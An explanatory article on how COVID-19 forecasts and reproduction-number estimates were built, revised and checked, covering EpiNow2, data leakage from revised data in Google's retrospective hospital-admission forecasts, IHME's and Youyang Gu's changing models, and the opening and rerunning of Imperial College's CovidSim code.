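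By June 2020 the site covered more than 90 countries, with regional estimates for six of them. It also forecast cases for the next 14 days, but the team warned that these forecasts were only indicative because they did not account for future changes in policy and behaviour.

The team released the method as EpiNow, a free package for the R programming language. Researchers in Australia used it with their own data to make estimates for each state, and the London team ran it on confidential data on British hospital admissions. The project's public repository, EpiForecasts' *National and subnational estimates of the time-varying reproduction number for Covid-19*, later included the commands to rerun the daily update.

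### The switch to EpiNow2

The first method had a flaw in steps 3 and 5. Gostic and colleagues warned that subtracting randomly drawn delays can bias R. Suppose that 1,000 people catch the virus on the same day, but their reports arrive over several weeks because their delays differ. Subtracting another random delay from each report spreads the estimated infection dates out further instead of returning them to one day, since a person with a long delay may have a short one subtracted, and vice versa. If a lockdown cuts infections overnight, the estimates will show a gradual decline that begins before the lockdown.

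In August 2020 the team moved the site to a new package, EpiNow2, which works in the other direction. It starts with a possible history of infections, calculates the reports that this history would produce, and compares them with the real ones. The second version of the paper, from December 2020, gives two main equations:

I(t) = R(t) × [w(1) × I(t − 1) + w(2) × I(t − 2) + …]

D(t) = d(0) × I(t) + d(1) × I(t − 1) + d(2) × I(t − 2) + …

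The first rearranges the earlier formula for R. In the second, D(t) is the expected number of reports on day t, and d(s) is the probability that a report arrives s days after the infection. The model multiplies D(t) by a factor for the day of the week, since many places report fewer cases at weekends, and allows for random variation around the result. It then finds the histories of R that best explain the reported cases, assuming that R changes fairly smoothly.

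At the same time, the team also limited the model to the last 12 weeks of data. It centred its starting assumption about R on 1 instead of 2.6, a value from the first weeks in Wuhan, because restrictions and caution had brought R close to 1 in most of the world. The team added estimates based on deaths to its site and changed its forecasts to hold R at its last estimated value. In December 2020 the ECDC switched to weekly figures, so the team had to start taking its daily counts from the WHO.

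The model still assumed that each country detected a constant share of infections, so an expansion of testing looked like a rise in R until testing settled at its new level. It also used one worldwide reporting delay for most places and kept it fixed for 12 weeks. If a country reported faster than that, the model overestimated how many cases were yet to be reported. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* compared EpiNow2 with a rival method that allowed the delays to change over time. The rival's developers believed it was the only method that could do this and also combine symptom dates with ordinary case counts.

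Backlogs were the most visible problem. The London group, EpiForecasts (2022), admitted in a post announcing the end of its site that it had "sometimes published nonsensical estimates" because nobody had time to check thousands of places every day. The method could handle weekly patterns but not sudden spikes or changes in reporting. Regional estimates for the United States were especially affected because reporting practices differed between states and kept changing. The US pages also received 800,000 of the site's 1.2 million page views.

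The group did not know whether the site had helped any government make a better decision. It thought its work had been most useful in Britain, where it knew the data well and talked to policymakers often. The site stopped on 31 March 2022, when a computing grant from Microsoft ran out.

### How much the estimates later changed

To test how well such estimates held up, Brockhaus and colleagues collected the R values that eight teams published for Germany between October 2020 and July 2021. They compared each value with the one the same team published 70 days after the date being estimated. Sam Abbott and Sebastian Funk, who worked on epiforecasts.io, were among the co-authors.

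A team at the Technical University of Ilmenau estimated R without explicitly correcting for reporting delays. Its estimates for eight days before publication later changed by 0.31 on average, and none of its 95% intervals for those days contained the later value. The Robert Koch Institute corrected for delays before calculating R. Its estimates were more stable, though it still tended to revise the newest ones upwards.

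For epiforecasts.io, coverage was close to 95% for estimates less than four days old or more than 14 days old, and moderately lower in between. The high coverage for the newest days partly reflects very wide intervals. The central estimates still moved, usually upwards when R was rising and downwards when it was falling. The model assumed that R changes smoothly, so its newest values mostly continued the recent trend and changed once further data showed that the trend had turned. Late data were not the main reason for these changes, since the WHO counts behind the estimates were rarely revised.

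These revisions sometimes changed whether the epidemic appeared to be growing or shrinking. For the most recent days, more than a third of the estimates from Ilmenau and from another German system, rtlive, later crossed 1. This happened less often for epiforecasts.io. About half of these reversals disappeared when the researchers ignored values between 0.97 and 1.03.

Stable estimates are not necessarily accurate, however. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research hardly revised its estimates, because each one averaged over more than two weeks of data. On 27 October 2020, the governor of Bavaria, Markus Söder, quoted the centre's R of 0.57 for his state, while the Robert Koch Institute's figure for the same day was 0.9. Opposition politicians used the lower number to demand looser restrictions. Nobody can observe R directly, so the study could not determine which team was right.

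*A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) reports on a September 2024 workshop whose participants found that there was still no agreed way to measure the accuracy of R estimates. They listed incomplete reports, late reports and erratic daily counts among the main difficulties, much as in 2020.

EpiNow2 remained in use after the website ended. In 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it for national and state estimates, according to an archived version of the CDC's *Behind the Model*. The CDC has since switched to a different statistical method that also produces estimates for smaller areas within states.

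### Data vintages

Revisions cause a further problem for anyone who tests a model on past data. *A worldwide epidemiological database for COVID-19 at fine-grained spatial resolution* notes that most governments revise their data retrospectively. A file downloaded today may therefore contain figures for August 2020 that differ a lot from those forecasters had at the time. A data vintage is the dataset as it stood on a given past date.

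*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a public archive of data vintages. The team, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, stored each figure with the day it describes and the day it was issued. When a user asks for the data "as of" a certain date, the archive returns the latest value issued by then for each day. In the worked example, a request for the data as of today would return 100, 80, 50 and 20. A request made a week later, without specifying a past date, would return 100 for all four days.

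A fair test of a forecasting model needs both versions. The model should get the 100, 80, 50 and 20 as its input, because those were the best figures forecasters had that day. The evaluator should compare its forecast with the final figures for the following weeks. Statisticians call it leakage if the model gets the final figures as input too, because it then has information that did not exist on the forecast date.

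### Google's reported 11% gain

A recent dispute shows how large the effect of leakage can be. Aygün and colleagues at Google published *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* in Nature in 2026. It describes ERA, which uses a language model to write and repeatedly improve scientific programs. In one of six tests, they used ERA to build models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead in 52 US states and territories.

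Google's team compared its forecasts for the 2024/25 season with the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many groups. Google's forecasts had an average weighted interval score, a measure of error, of 25.9, which was 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.1. But Google's team made its forecasts after the season with revised data, while the groups behind the ensemble made theirs during the season with the data available at the time.

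A forecaster at the University of Virginia had already raised this concern about the preprint in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025). He called the result intriguing but warned that models that look strong on past data often fail in live use, partly because agencies later fill in and correct their reports.

Bracher and Funk (2026) then measured the effect in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. They got the forecasts from Google's team and sorted them by how much the last figure available on the forecast date was later revised. In the table, a ratio below 1 means Google's forecasts had the smaller error.

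| Later revision of the last figure | Share of forecasts | Google's error ÷ ensemble's error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's forecasts were no better than the ensemble's where the data barely changed, but appeared 31% better where the last figure changed by more than a quarter. The result was similar when changes were measured by the number of admissions added or removed. Google's forecasts appeared 19% better than the ensemble's for changes of more than 25 admissions, and 1% worse for changes of at most one.

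A small share of the forecasts produced a large part of the gain. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference in error. In those nine, the ensemble's average error was 189 and Google's was 88. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the difference, and reporting is especially unreliable around the holidays.

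Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The table is strong evidence that it explains most of the gain, but not quite proof that it explains virtually all of it. Without the forecasts with revisions above 25%, Google's error is still 7% lower than the ensemble's. Smaller revisions may well account for that too, and the forecasts are sorted only by the revision to the last figure, though earlier figures may also have changed. Rerunning Google's models on the original vintages would test this more directly.

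Aygün and colleagues had written in their paper that they ignored "potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". Bracher and Funk promised to link to any reply from Aygün's team, but the August 2026 version of the re-analysis has no such link. It does mention that a revised version of Google's system performed very well during the 2025/26 season in live forecasting, where such leakage is impossible.

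## Refitting one team's model as new data arrive

Corrected data improve a forecast only if the team runs its model again. Refitting means re-estimating the model's parameters from newer data, and some teams did it every day. But many releases in 2020 changed more than the data. Two widely followed American models, from IHME and Youyang Gu, kept the same names through major changes.

### What an update can change

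A new release can differ from the previous one for three main reasons.

- New data. The team adds the latest counts and estimates the same parameters again. Any difference comes from the counts, including corrections to old ones, so an evaluator can score all the releases together as one model.
- New assumptions. The team changes a value that it chose rather than estimated, such as the share of infections that kill or the date when a state will reopen. The equations stay the same. Earlier scores are still some guide to the model's accuracy, but errors caused by the old value may disappear and new ones may replace them.
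- A new model. The team replaces the equations or adds a new kind of data, and keeps the name. Earlier scores then describe a model that no longer exists, and an evaluator should start a separate record.

When a team changes its model and also adds new data, it can measure the effect of each by running the old model on the new data. Suppose it forecast 60,000 deaths in April and 130,000 in May, and April's model gives 80,000 when run on May's data. The new data then account for 20,000 of the increase and the new model for the other 50,000. Readers can't work out this split from the two published forecasts alone.

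### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is a formal way to carry what a team has already learned into the next refit. The team starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of a parameter. When new data arrive, the team calculates how likely those data would be under each value and raises the probability of the values that fit them best. The updated probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the following week.

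Suppose a town had 100 new infections last week, and a team thinks R is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.2. With a five-day generation interval, it expects 86 infections this week if R is 0.9 and 129 if R is 1.2. The town then records 110. If counts vary only by chance, a count of 110 is about five times as likely with an R of 1.2 as with 0.9, so the team raises its probability that R is 1.2 from 50% to about 83% and starts the next week from that figure.

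Avelar, del Coco and colleagues (2021), in *Weekly Sequential Bayesian Updating Improves Prediction of Deaths*, refitted a model each week for Santa Catarina, a state of about 7 million people in southern Brazil. They used an Imperial College London model that infers infections from deaths. For each week from 31 May 2020 to 31 January 2021, they ran it on the data available that week and forecast deaths for the next 30 days. They did the same with four modified versions that also used reported cases.

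All five versions were about equally accurate for the first 7 to 10 days. After that, the original model's errors grew while those of the modified versions were steadier. The original did worst during and just after peaks in deaths. Because it used only deaths, it detected peaks late and predicted that infections were still growing even though reported cases had begun to fall.

The forecasts improved because the team added case data, which made each modified version a new model. Despite its title, the study does not show that weekly updating improves forecasts, because the team also updated the original model every week. The comparison is still useful because the team ran every version on the same dates with the same data vintages. A team that replaces its model can use this design to show whether the new one is better.

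Based on an earlier estimate for Brazil, Avelar and colleagues expected true infections to be about 11.5 times the reported number. After they fitted the model, the average ratio was close to 7.5 in one region and below 2.5 in another, so they concluded that Santa Catarina missed fewer infections than they had assumed. They warned that these figures are uncertain because their method has trouble distinguishing a large number of infected people with a low R from a small number with a high R.

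Reusing the previous week's estimates saved computing time. The first fit needed 2,400 warm-up steps, in which the program searches for plausible parameter values, and later fits needed only 600. But if a team uses last week's posterior as its prior and then refits the model to the whole history, it counts the older data twice and becomes too confident. Using the old estimates only as a starting point for the search avoids this. Avelar and colleagues describe their method both as using the old estimates as a prior and as using them as a starting point.

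Computing time limits how often a team can refit. COVIDici, a French model, took more than four hours on 115 processor cores. If the work divides evenly, a laptop with eight equally fast cores would need more than two days, too long for daily refitting.

### How IHME's model changed

IHME changed its data, its assumptions and its model within about four months. It built the first version with the University of Washington's medical school to estimate when hospitals would run short of beds and staff, according to its *We look back at a year of COVID-19* (2021). The curve fit it released on 26 March 2020 relied on data from places where the epidemic had come earlier. Christopher Murray, the institute's director, explained that summer in the Los Angeles Times' *My research team makes COVID-19 death projections* that data from Wuhan, Italy and Spain had shown a predictable gap between the start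 of social distancing and the peak in deaths. His team applied that relationship to the United States.

In late March, IHME's model projected 81,114 US deaths over four months, with a 95% range from 38,242 to 162,106. Projections for single states changed quickly as new counts arrived. For New York, IHME projected 10,243 deaths on 27 March, 15,546 on 30 March and 16,262 on 3 April, according to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, a reprint of an April 2020 article from the health news site STAT.

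On 5 April, IHME (2020) made its first large downward revision, cutting its forecast of the beds and ventilators hospitals would need. It credited "a massive infusion of new data" from several states. It now predicted that hospitals would need about 25,000 ventilators and be short 16,323 intensive-care beds. The projected number of deaths hardly changed, at 81,766. IHME had mainly changed its assumptions about how American hospitals treat patients, including how long patients stay and how many need a ventilator.

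The same release also used data from more places where deaths had peaked. A week earlier, Wuhan had been the only one, but IHME could now add seven regions of Italy and Spain. A few days later, IHME cut its projection of US deaths by 4 August to about 60,000, and the following week it raised the projection to 68,000. Projected deaths in Massachusetts rose 46%, from 5,625 on 8 April to 8,219 on 13 April.

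Murray's team predicted the national peak well. Its first projections put the peak on 15 April, and he gives the actual date as 16 April. But the model's curve had to fall quickly after the peak, while actual deaths stayed high for weeks in the United States and Europe. By 4 May the United States had recorded 68,919 deaths, more than IHME had projected for August in either of its mid-April releases.

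In early May, IHME combined its curve with an SEIR model. The combined model also used data on people's movements, testing, population density and outdoor temperature. Projected deaths by August rose from about 72,000 to more than 130,000. Most of the increase probably came from the change of model, because new counts alone could not have raised the old model's projection that much unless its assumed decline had also changed.

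A third version followed by early July. It added mask use, air pollution, smoking, altitude and the seasonal pattern of pneumonia deaths. It also offered three scenarios:

- governments continued to relax social distancing;
- 95% of people wore masks;
- governments reimposed distancing once daily deaths passed a set level, as in IHME's October projection for Iran.

Murray wrote that the new projection of more than 208,000 deaths by November replaced an earlier one of more than 179,000 by October. Part of that increase came from the extra month, so comparing releases now required more care. The reported count on 1 November was 230,995, about 11% above the new projection.

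### Two tests of the prediction intervals

Researchers outside IHME began checking its forecasts within days of their release. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared the deaths reported in each state with IHME's 95% prediction interval from the day before. If the intervals were right, the reported deaths would fall inside them in about 95% of states. The table shows the results for the 11 dates for which IHME had published a next-day forecast.

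| Date of deaths | IHME version | States inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the interval | More deaths than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | First release | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | First release | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | First release | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | First release | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | April updates | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 8 April | April updates | 82% | 14% | 4% |
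| 13 April | April updates | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 17 April | April updates | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 April | April updates | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 29 April | April updates | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | SEIR added | 45% | 47% | 8% |

Coverage improved greatly in April, but mainly because IHME made the intervals much wider. The central forecasts did not become more accurate, and on 4 and 13 April they were somewhat worse. When IHME introduced its new model in early May, the intervals narrowed again and coverage fell by half.

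Newer data did not improve the forecasts in the first release of IHME's model. Deaths on 1 April fell inside the interval published three days earlier in 43% of states, inside the one from two days earlier in 37%, and inside the one from the day before in only 24%. In the 25 places where deaths on 31 March were above the next-day interval, the errors closely matched those of the forecasts made a day earlier, so another day of data had hardly corrected them.

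Next-day deaths in a single state are a harsh test, because many states report few deaths one day and catch up the next, so reporting noise probably explains some of the misses. It may explain more of them on 2 May, since the new model used death counts that IHME had smoothed over as many as ten days on either side. Its intervals therefore described the trend more than the count for a particular day. Marchant and colleagues reply that people who allocate beds and staff need to know the local risk, not the uncertainty of a smoothed average. Even so, readers should have compared the May intervals with averaged counts. Smoothing is a weaker defence of the March releases, because IHME did not start using a moving average of deaths until April.

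The second test, *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020), covered longer horizons and more models. It examined forecasts of daily deaths in New York State between 25 March and 5 June from IHME, Gu, Los Alamos and the University of Texas at Austin. For horizons of 1 to 14 days, 45.7% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals that IHME published in March. That share was 26% for forecasts from 3 April to 3 May, when the intervals were 300 to 2,000 deaths wide, and 47.4% after IHME introduced its new model. The table gives the results for the other three teams.

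| Model | Outside the 95% interval, 1 day ahead | Outside the 95% interval, 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gu, forecasts before 1 May | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Gu, forecasts from 1 May | 28.6% | 13.6% |
| University of Texas | 14.6% | 67.5% |
| Los Alamos | 40.0% | 9.1% |

Only 10.2% of all forecasts came within 10% of the reported deaths. Los Alamos had the best coverage overall, but its forecasts began on 16 April, too late to inform the decisions New York made in March.

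The teams were predicting counts from different sources. Gu and Los Alamos used daily reports from Johns Hopkins University, and IHME used counts from the New York Times. In May, Texas switched from the Times to a corrected Johns Hopkins series that listed a negative number of deaths for 19 April. The Times began including probable deaths on 7 May, which caused a spike in its data. Chin and colleagues scored each model against its developers' source and against the others, and no model was clearly best on any of them. Gu advised readers to compare his intervals with a seven-day average, which would probably have improved his score.

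Every forecast that IHME made between 25 and 31 March for intensive-care beds in New York on 1 April was too high. The actual number fell outside the forecasts' uncertainty intervals, even though these were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April, the forecasts were too low. In late April, the model predicted that New York would need no intensive-care beds for COVID-19 by mid-May.

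All five researchers behind the first of these two papers also worked on the second, so the papers do not independently confirm each other. However, they used different forecast horizons and different death counts, and both found that IHME's coverage improved in April and fell again in May.

### The dispute over IHME's revisions

Murray defended the revisions in the Los Angeles Times, writing that "a model should change as frequently as new data emerge" and as researchers learn more about what drives the epidemic. In his example, mobile-phone data on people's movements predicted transmission well early in the epidemic but less well by May, perhaps because more people wore masks when they went out. A team that kept assuming the earlier relationship would have made worse forecasts.

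Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told STAT that the model's constant changes were "evidence of its lack of reliability as a predictive tool." She said it had started with so little American data that each addition changed it substantially. Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine objected to the assumption behind the curve, because social distancing probably did not have the same effect everywhere. They thought American deaths could stay high for longer than China's because American rules were looser. The slow decline in American deaths in April and May supported their view.

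Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, answered that the changes in its projections were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted." He was right about New York, where the 3 April projection of 16,262 was well inside the range of 5,167 to 26,444 from a week earlier. The national ranges matched actual deaths less well. About 160,000 Americans had died by the start of August, according to NDTV's *The 27-Year-Old MIT Grad Who Became A Covid Data Superstar* (2021), a reprint of a Bloomberg profile of Gu. The late March range, which reached 162,106, barely included that number. The extra data in early April led IHME to publish a narrower range on 5 April, which stopped at 136,401 and missed it. A mid-April range reached 175,965 and included it again.

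Frequent revision is therefore a weak argument against the model. Transmission models also need refitting, and their results can move just as far, as the Santa Clara estimates of R did after one more week of deaths. An SEIR model could also make the same mistake. KQED cites one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that projected US cases would level off at about 600,000 in mid-April, and praised it for being close so far, but cases then kept rising. The better criticisms of IHME's first model are that it could not represent a slow decline and that its early intervals were far too narrow.

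IHME's defenders can also argue that its first model was not a forecast. In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, the philosopher Schroeder (2021) cites the heading on IHME's website, which said the projections assumed "full social distancing through May 2020." This meant strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools and non-essential businesses, and severe limits on travel. The model assumed that states without these measures would adopt them within seven days, but many never did. Schroeder concludes that the projected 60,000 deaths were best understood as a scenario projection, and close to a best case. The 107,000 deaths that the country had recorded by the end of May could not prove the projection wrong, because the condition was never met.

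Schroeder admits that IHME encouraged people to read the model as a forecast. Its website used the word "forecasting", and Murray told Politico, "We were willing to make a forecast." Hospitals, the model's original users, needed a forecast to prepare for the patients who would actually arrive. Government officials also treated the model as a forecast. On 19 April, President Trump cited the figure of 60,000 as a sign that the fight against the virus would soon be over. Schroeder discloses that he was a visiting fellow at IHME in 2010 and had since written and edited work with Murray, but says he had not discussed the model with anyone there during the pandemic.

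His argument is convincing for the August totals but not for the next-day intervals, which failed as forecasts. Most people who died on 31 March had caught the virus weeks earlier, so whether states kept their rules in May could not have affected that day's count.

### Youyang Gu's model

Gu built a model alone in about a week. He had degrees in computer science and mathematics and had worked in finance, but had no experience with infectious diseases. His website opened on 5 April 2020, and by late May it covered 71 countries and every US state. Roberts (2021), in *La ciencia es un método para encontrar la verdad*, the Spanish version of an MIT Technology Review profile, describes how the model worked:

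1. A program chose values for a set of parameters, such as R before and after people began distancing, and the dates when a lockdown started and ended.
2. An SEIR simulator used those values to calculate daily infections, then multiplied them by the share of infections that kill to get deaths.
3. The program compared the simulated deaths with the deaths that Johns Hopkins had reported for that place.
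4. It repeated this for thousands of combinations of values, looking for those that best matched the past, and ran them forward to make the forecast.

Gu called the search machine learning. It used only data on past deaths because he thought other sources mostly added noise. He ran the model every day on his laptop, which took about an hour.

The daily runs added new data automatically, but Gu also changed the model by hand. *Past Updates* (Gu, 2021) lists these changes by date. On 15 April he began to assume that social distancing would ease from 1 June, which raised his projections. On 1 May he added each state's reopening date, and on 1 June he lowered his US projections because of better treatments, mask-wearing and slow reopenings. In July he extended the forecasts to 1 November and allowed for a possible autumn wave. He made another major update on 23 July to try to account better for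 the summer rise in deaths. Readers can use the list to connect a jump in the forecast to a particular decision, but it doesn't give the size of each effect.

One of these assumptions caused a large error. In May, Gu projected 180,000 US deaths by August, which he later said was far too many. He had fixed the share of infections that were fatal at about 1%, but he estimates that it fell to about 0.4% in the summer. New data could not correct the model while this value stayed fixed. He changed the assumption, and his projections came down.

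Gu's best-known success was his last forecast. On 5 October he predicted 231,000 US deaths by 1 November, with a range of 221,000 to 245,000. Johns Hopkins reported 230,995. In May he had also predicted the dates when US deaths would reach 70,000, 80,000, 90,000 and 100,000, and Roberts found all four were right, with some rounding.

A difference of five deaths reflects luck more than the model's accuracy. Gu's range was 24,000 deaths wide. If his errors followed a bell curve of that width, the chance of matching the count to the nearest thousand was about 6%. He was also forecasting a cumulative total, most of which was already known on 5 October. In New York, 31.1% of daily deaths fell outside his intervals. IHME's first model similarly predicted the April peak to within a day, but then missed the slow decline. Better evidence for Gu's model comes from Nicholas Reich, who compared dozens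 of models over many months and found it consistently among the best.

Gu announced on 28 September that he would stop forecasting deaths. He told Roberts he was stopping because many other teams were by then forecasting them well. Reich gave Bloomberg a similar explanation and added that a combination of all the models had proved the most accurate. The work took as many hours as a demanding full-time job, and Gu was unpaid and living on his savings. He did not give this as a reason, but it would have made continuing difficult.

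Murray argued that Gu's model would have missed the winter surge. "He had the epidemic going away in the winter," he told Bloomberg, whereas IHME had accounted for seasonality since May. Gu's log shows that he had allowed for an autumn wave since July, which contradicts part of Murray's claim. But Gu's final forecast ended on 1 November, before the winter surge, so nobody can tell whether his model would have predicted the surge's size.

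In November 2020, Gu returned with daily estimates of how many Americans had actually been infected, which few other teams were producing. He ended those too in March 2021, because he felt he had contributed what he could and preferred to leave the field to others, as he explained in *Lessons from the pandemic's superstar data scientist, Youyang Gu* (Roberts, 2021). He had published the SEIR simulator in June 2020 without the program that chose its parameters, so another team could not simply take over the daily death forecasts.

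## Opening the code, data and past forecasts

Gu released only part of his program, but most teams released none of theirs. In a sample of 46 early COVID-19 modelling papers, only a quarter came with code. Outsiders could therefore rarely update a forecast themselves. Even when the code was public, they needed several other things to do so.

### What an outsider needs

To renew a forecast without its authors, an outsider needs:

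- Input data. New counts must keep arriving from a public source in the same form. With only the file behind an old forecast, an outsider can repeat that forecast but can't renew it.
- Code. This includes the programs that clean the data and fit the model, as well as the model itself.
- Parameter values. There can be a lot of them. CovidSim, the Imperial College London model behind the projections of 16 March 2020, has 940 inputs, although many have no effect on a COVID-19 simulation.
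- Computing power. Some models run on a laptop in under a minute, while the French model COVIDici took hours on 115 processor cores.
- A record of judgement calls. An outsider has to know why the authors chose an assumption, such as the date when distancing would end, to decide when to change it. Gu's dated list of changes is an example.
- A licence. Copyright normally prevents people from adapting and republishing someone else's code without permission, even if the code is on a public website. CovidSim's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone change and redistribute the code if they pass on their version under the same terms.

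Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and their colleagues turned some of these requirements into a 22-question checklist. In *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)*, Pokutnaya, Van Panhuis and colleagues (2023) had four reviewers apply it to the 46 papers, which dated from 13 March to 30 July 2020. Thirty-nine were preprints.

| What the paper provided | Share of papers |
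|---|---|
| A description of the model in the paper itself | 92% |
| Openly accessible input data | 70% |
| The name of the software | 62% |
| All parameter values in one place | 39% |
| The model's code | 25% |
| An explanation of how data, code and software produced the results | 19% |
| The version of the operating system | 2% |

The figure for data is less reliable than the one for code, because the reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper's data were open. Journal peer review hardly improved how well papers met the checklist. Four of the ten highest- and lowest-ranked papers had since moved from a preprint server to a journal, and only one of those four had added a checklist item, a reference to the software it used.

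None of the 22 questions covers the code's licence, the computing power or the reasons for the assumptions. A paper could therefore satisfy all 22 and still not give outsiders enough information to judge when an assumption no longer held.

### How open the prominent models were

Sharing was more common among the best-known models. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* (Zavalis and Ioannidis, 2022) summarises a 2020 review by Jalali, DiGennaro and Sridhar of the 29 most-referenced models on a list compiled by the CDC. Of these, 48% shared their code and 60% shared their data, while 80% had a funding statement and 80% had a conflict-of-interest statement. Such statements help readers judge whether a model's makers had a reason to favour a particular answer, but they don't help anyone rerun the model.

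So outsiders could not even start work on about half of the most prominent models. Zavalis and Ioannidis found less sharing in a larger sample of 1,338 open-access papers on infectious disease models from 2019 and 2021, of which 818 were about COVID-19. They used software to search each paper for phrases about available code or data, then checked a tenth of the results by hand. After correcting for the software's mistakes, they estimated that 26% of the papers shared code and 41% shared data. In the uncorrected results, 25% of COVID-19 papers from 2021 shared code, compared with 14% of other papers from that year.

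They did not test whether the shared code worked, so the share of models that an outsider could run is probably lower. Asking modellers for their code is not much of an alternative, since only 1.6% of the simulation modellers asked in an earlier study that they cite agreed to share it. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* describes the culture of sharing code in the field as "still in its infancy".

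### Report 9 and the missing code

Report 9, Imperial College London's projections of 16 March 2020, made code sharing a public controversy. Neil Ferguson's group produced the projections with a model it had originally developed for influenza. The model simulates about 70 million individuals in the UK, who meet others at home, at school, at work and in the community. Each time an infected person meets an uninfected one, the virus has some chance of spreading.

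Report 9 compared several combinations of isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, distancing for people over 70 or for everyone, and closing schools and universities. *The coronavirus response* calls this format "without-and-with interventions". With no measures, the model projected up to half a million deaths in the UK. In one of the strictest scenarios, closures and general distancing began whenever weekly intensive-care admissions passed 60 and stopped when they fell below 15. The model projected 8,700 deaths in that scenario.

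Neither number was a forecast. Britain did intervene, but *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) points out that the lockdown it imposed was not one of the scenarios. The official death count later passed 40,000, which shows that conditions differed from those in the strict scenario but is weak evidence about the model's accuracy under other conditions.

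Outsiders could not check any of this in March because the group had not published the code, although Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* states that parts of it had been published and peer-reviewed in 2005 and 2006. By 2020, the program was a single file of about 15,000 lines that the group had worked on for a decade. A Royal Society initiative called RAMP and programmers from Microsoft and GitHub, a code-sharing website, helped the group rebuild it. The group released the new version, CovidSim, in May 2020. The original code was still not public when Rice and colleagues published their paper that October.

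Some software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer who had helped to clean up the code before its release, said it had done better in automated checks than much modern code, and that most of the bugs were in unused parts of the program. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, said the group had worked without the rigour of commercial developers, but he did not think the code was fundamentally flawed.

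These judgements are compatible because untidy code can give correct results. But such code is harder for people who didn't write it to change safely, and keeping a forecast current means repeatedly changing the code or its inputs.

### Reruns by outsiders

Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge made the first well-known check. He had co-founded Codecheck, a project whose members rerun the code behind scientific papers, and CODECHECK (2020) issued its certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. According to DAMTP, his department, Eglen reran the simulations on a university high-performance computer with help from Kacper Kornet. His results were identical to those Ferguson had obtained with the new code.

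Most of the new figures differed from those in Report 9 by less than 5%. Imperial College London says they differ because the new program always produces the same output from the same starting values, it uses slightly different population data, and the new figures are averages of ten runs instead of the result of one.

The University of Cambridge noted that Eglen did not review the epidemiology when he reran the code. If the group had assumed the wrong value of R, his rerun would have reproduced the error. Eglen (2020) explains in *CODECHECK Certificate 2020-011*, written for another Imperial paper, that such a check does not establish whether the original analysis is correct.

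Another team, working for RAMP, got access to the original unpublished code and reproduced Report 9's results exactly on Microsoft's cloud computers, but not on a Linux machine. The team did not look for the cause because Imperial no longer supported that version of the code. This is a practical reason to record the computing environment, which hardly any of the 46 papers did.

Rice and colleagues, four physicists and simulation specialists in Edinburgh, not epidemiologists, went further and changed the inputs. While first reproducing the main results of Report 9, they noticed a discrepancy that readers could not have found from the report alone: the input file for one scenario left out university closures, although the report's description of the measure included them.

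They then compared the model with actual deaths. R values of 3.0 to 3.5 fitted best, higher than the 2.2 and 2.4 used in the Report 9 scenarios they reran. With a five-day generation interval, raising R from 2.4 to 3.0 makes daily infections after four weeks about 3.5 times as high. To match the deaths, the epidemic also had to start earlier than Report 9 suggested.

The Edinburgh team's work shows that outsiders could update CovidSim once they had the code and input files. The good fit does not show that the model would have forecast the first wave in March, because the team set each simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April and chose R after seeing the later deaths. They also acknowledge that changing other parameters could have produced a similar fit.

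The rerun drew attention to an odd result in Report 9's tables. Adding school closures to case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s increased total deaths in the model. The closures reduced the first wave, so more people were still susceptible when schools reopened. Infections then rose among younger people while the over-70s were still distancing. When the over-70s stopped distancing, a third and deadlier wave reached them. This result depends on the measures ending on schedule and on no vaccine arriving before the later waves.

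Even with open code, this update was out of date in some respects when it came out. The team wrote the paper in June 2020, and the BMJ published it on 7 October, when infections were rising again. One expert told the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, that predictions of how to control the second wave would have been more useful than "an analysis of historical options". The expert also worried that people would apply the finding about closures to the second wave, in which universities appeared to be centres of infection.

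### A stress test of CovidSim

The RAMP team also tested how much CovidSim's results depend on inputs that nobody knows precisely. It picked 60 of the 940 inputs to vary, with advice from Imperial's modellers, and narrowed them down to the 19 that mattered most. It then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two Report 9 scenarios, using different combinations of values for those 19 inputs.

Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths in the strict scenario. The average across the runs was almost twice as high, and a few combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many deaths as Report 9. Relative to its average, the number of deaths varied about three times as much as the inputs in this scenario and twice as much in the looser one.

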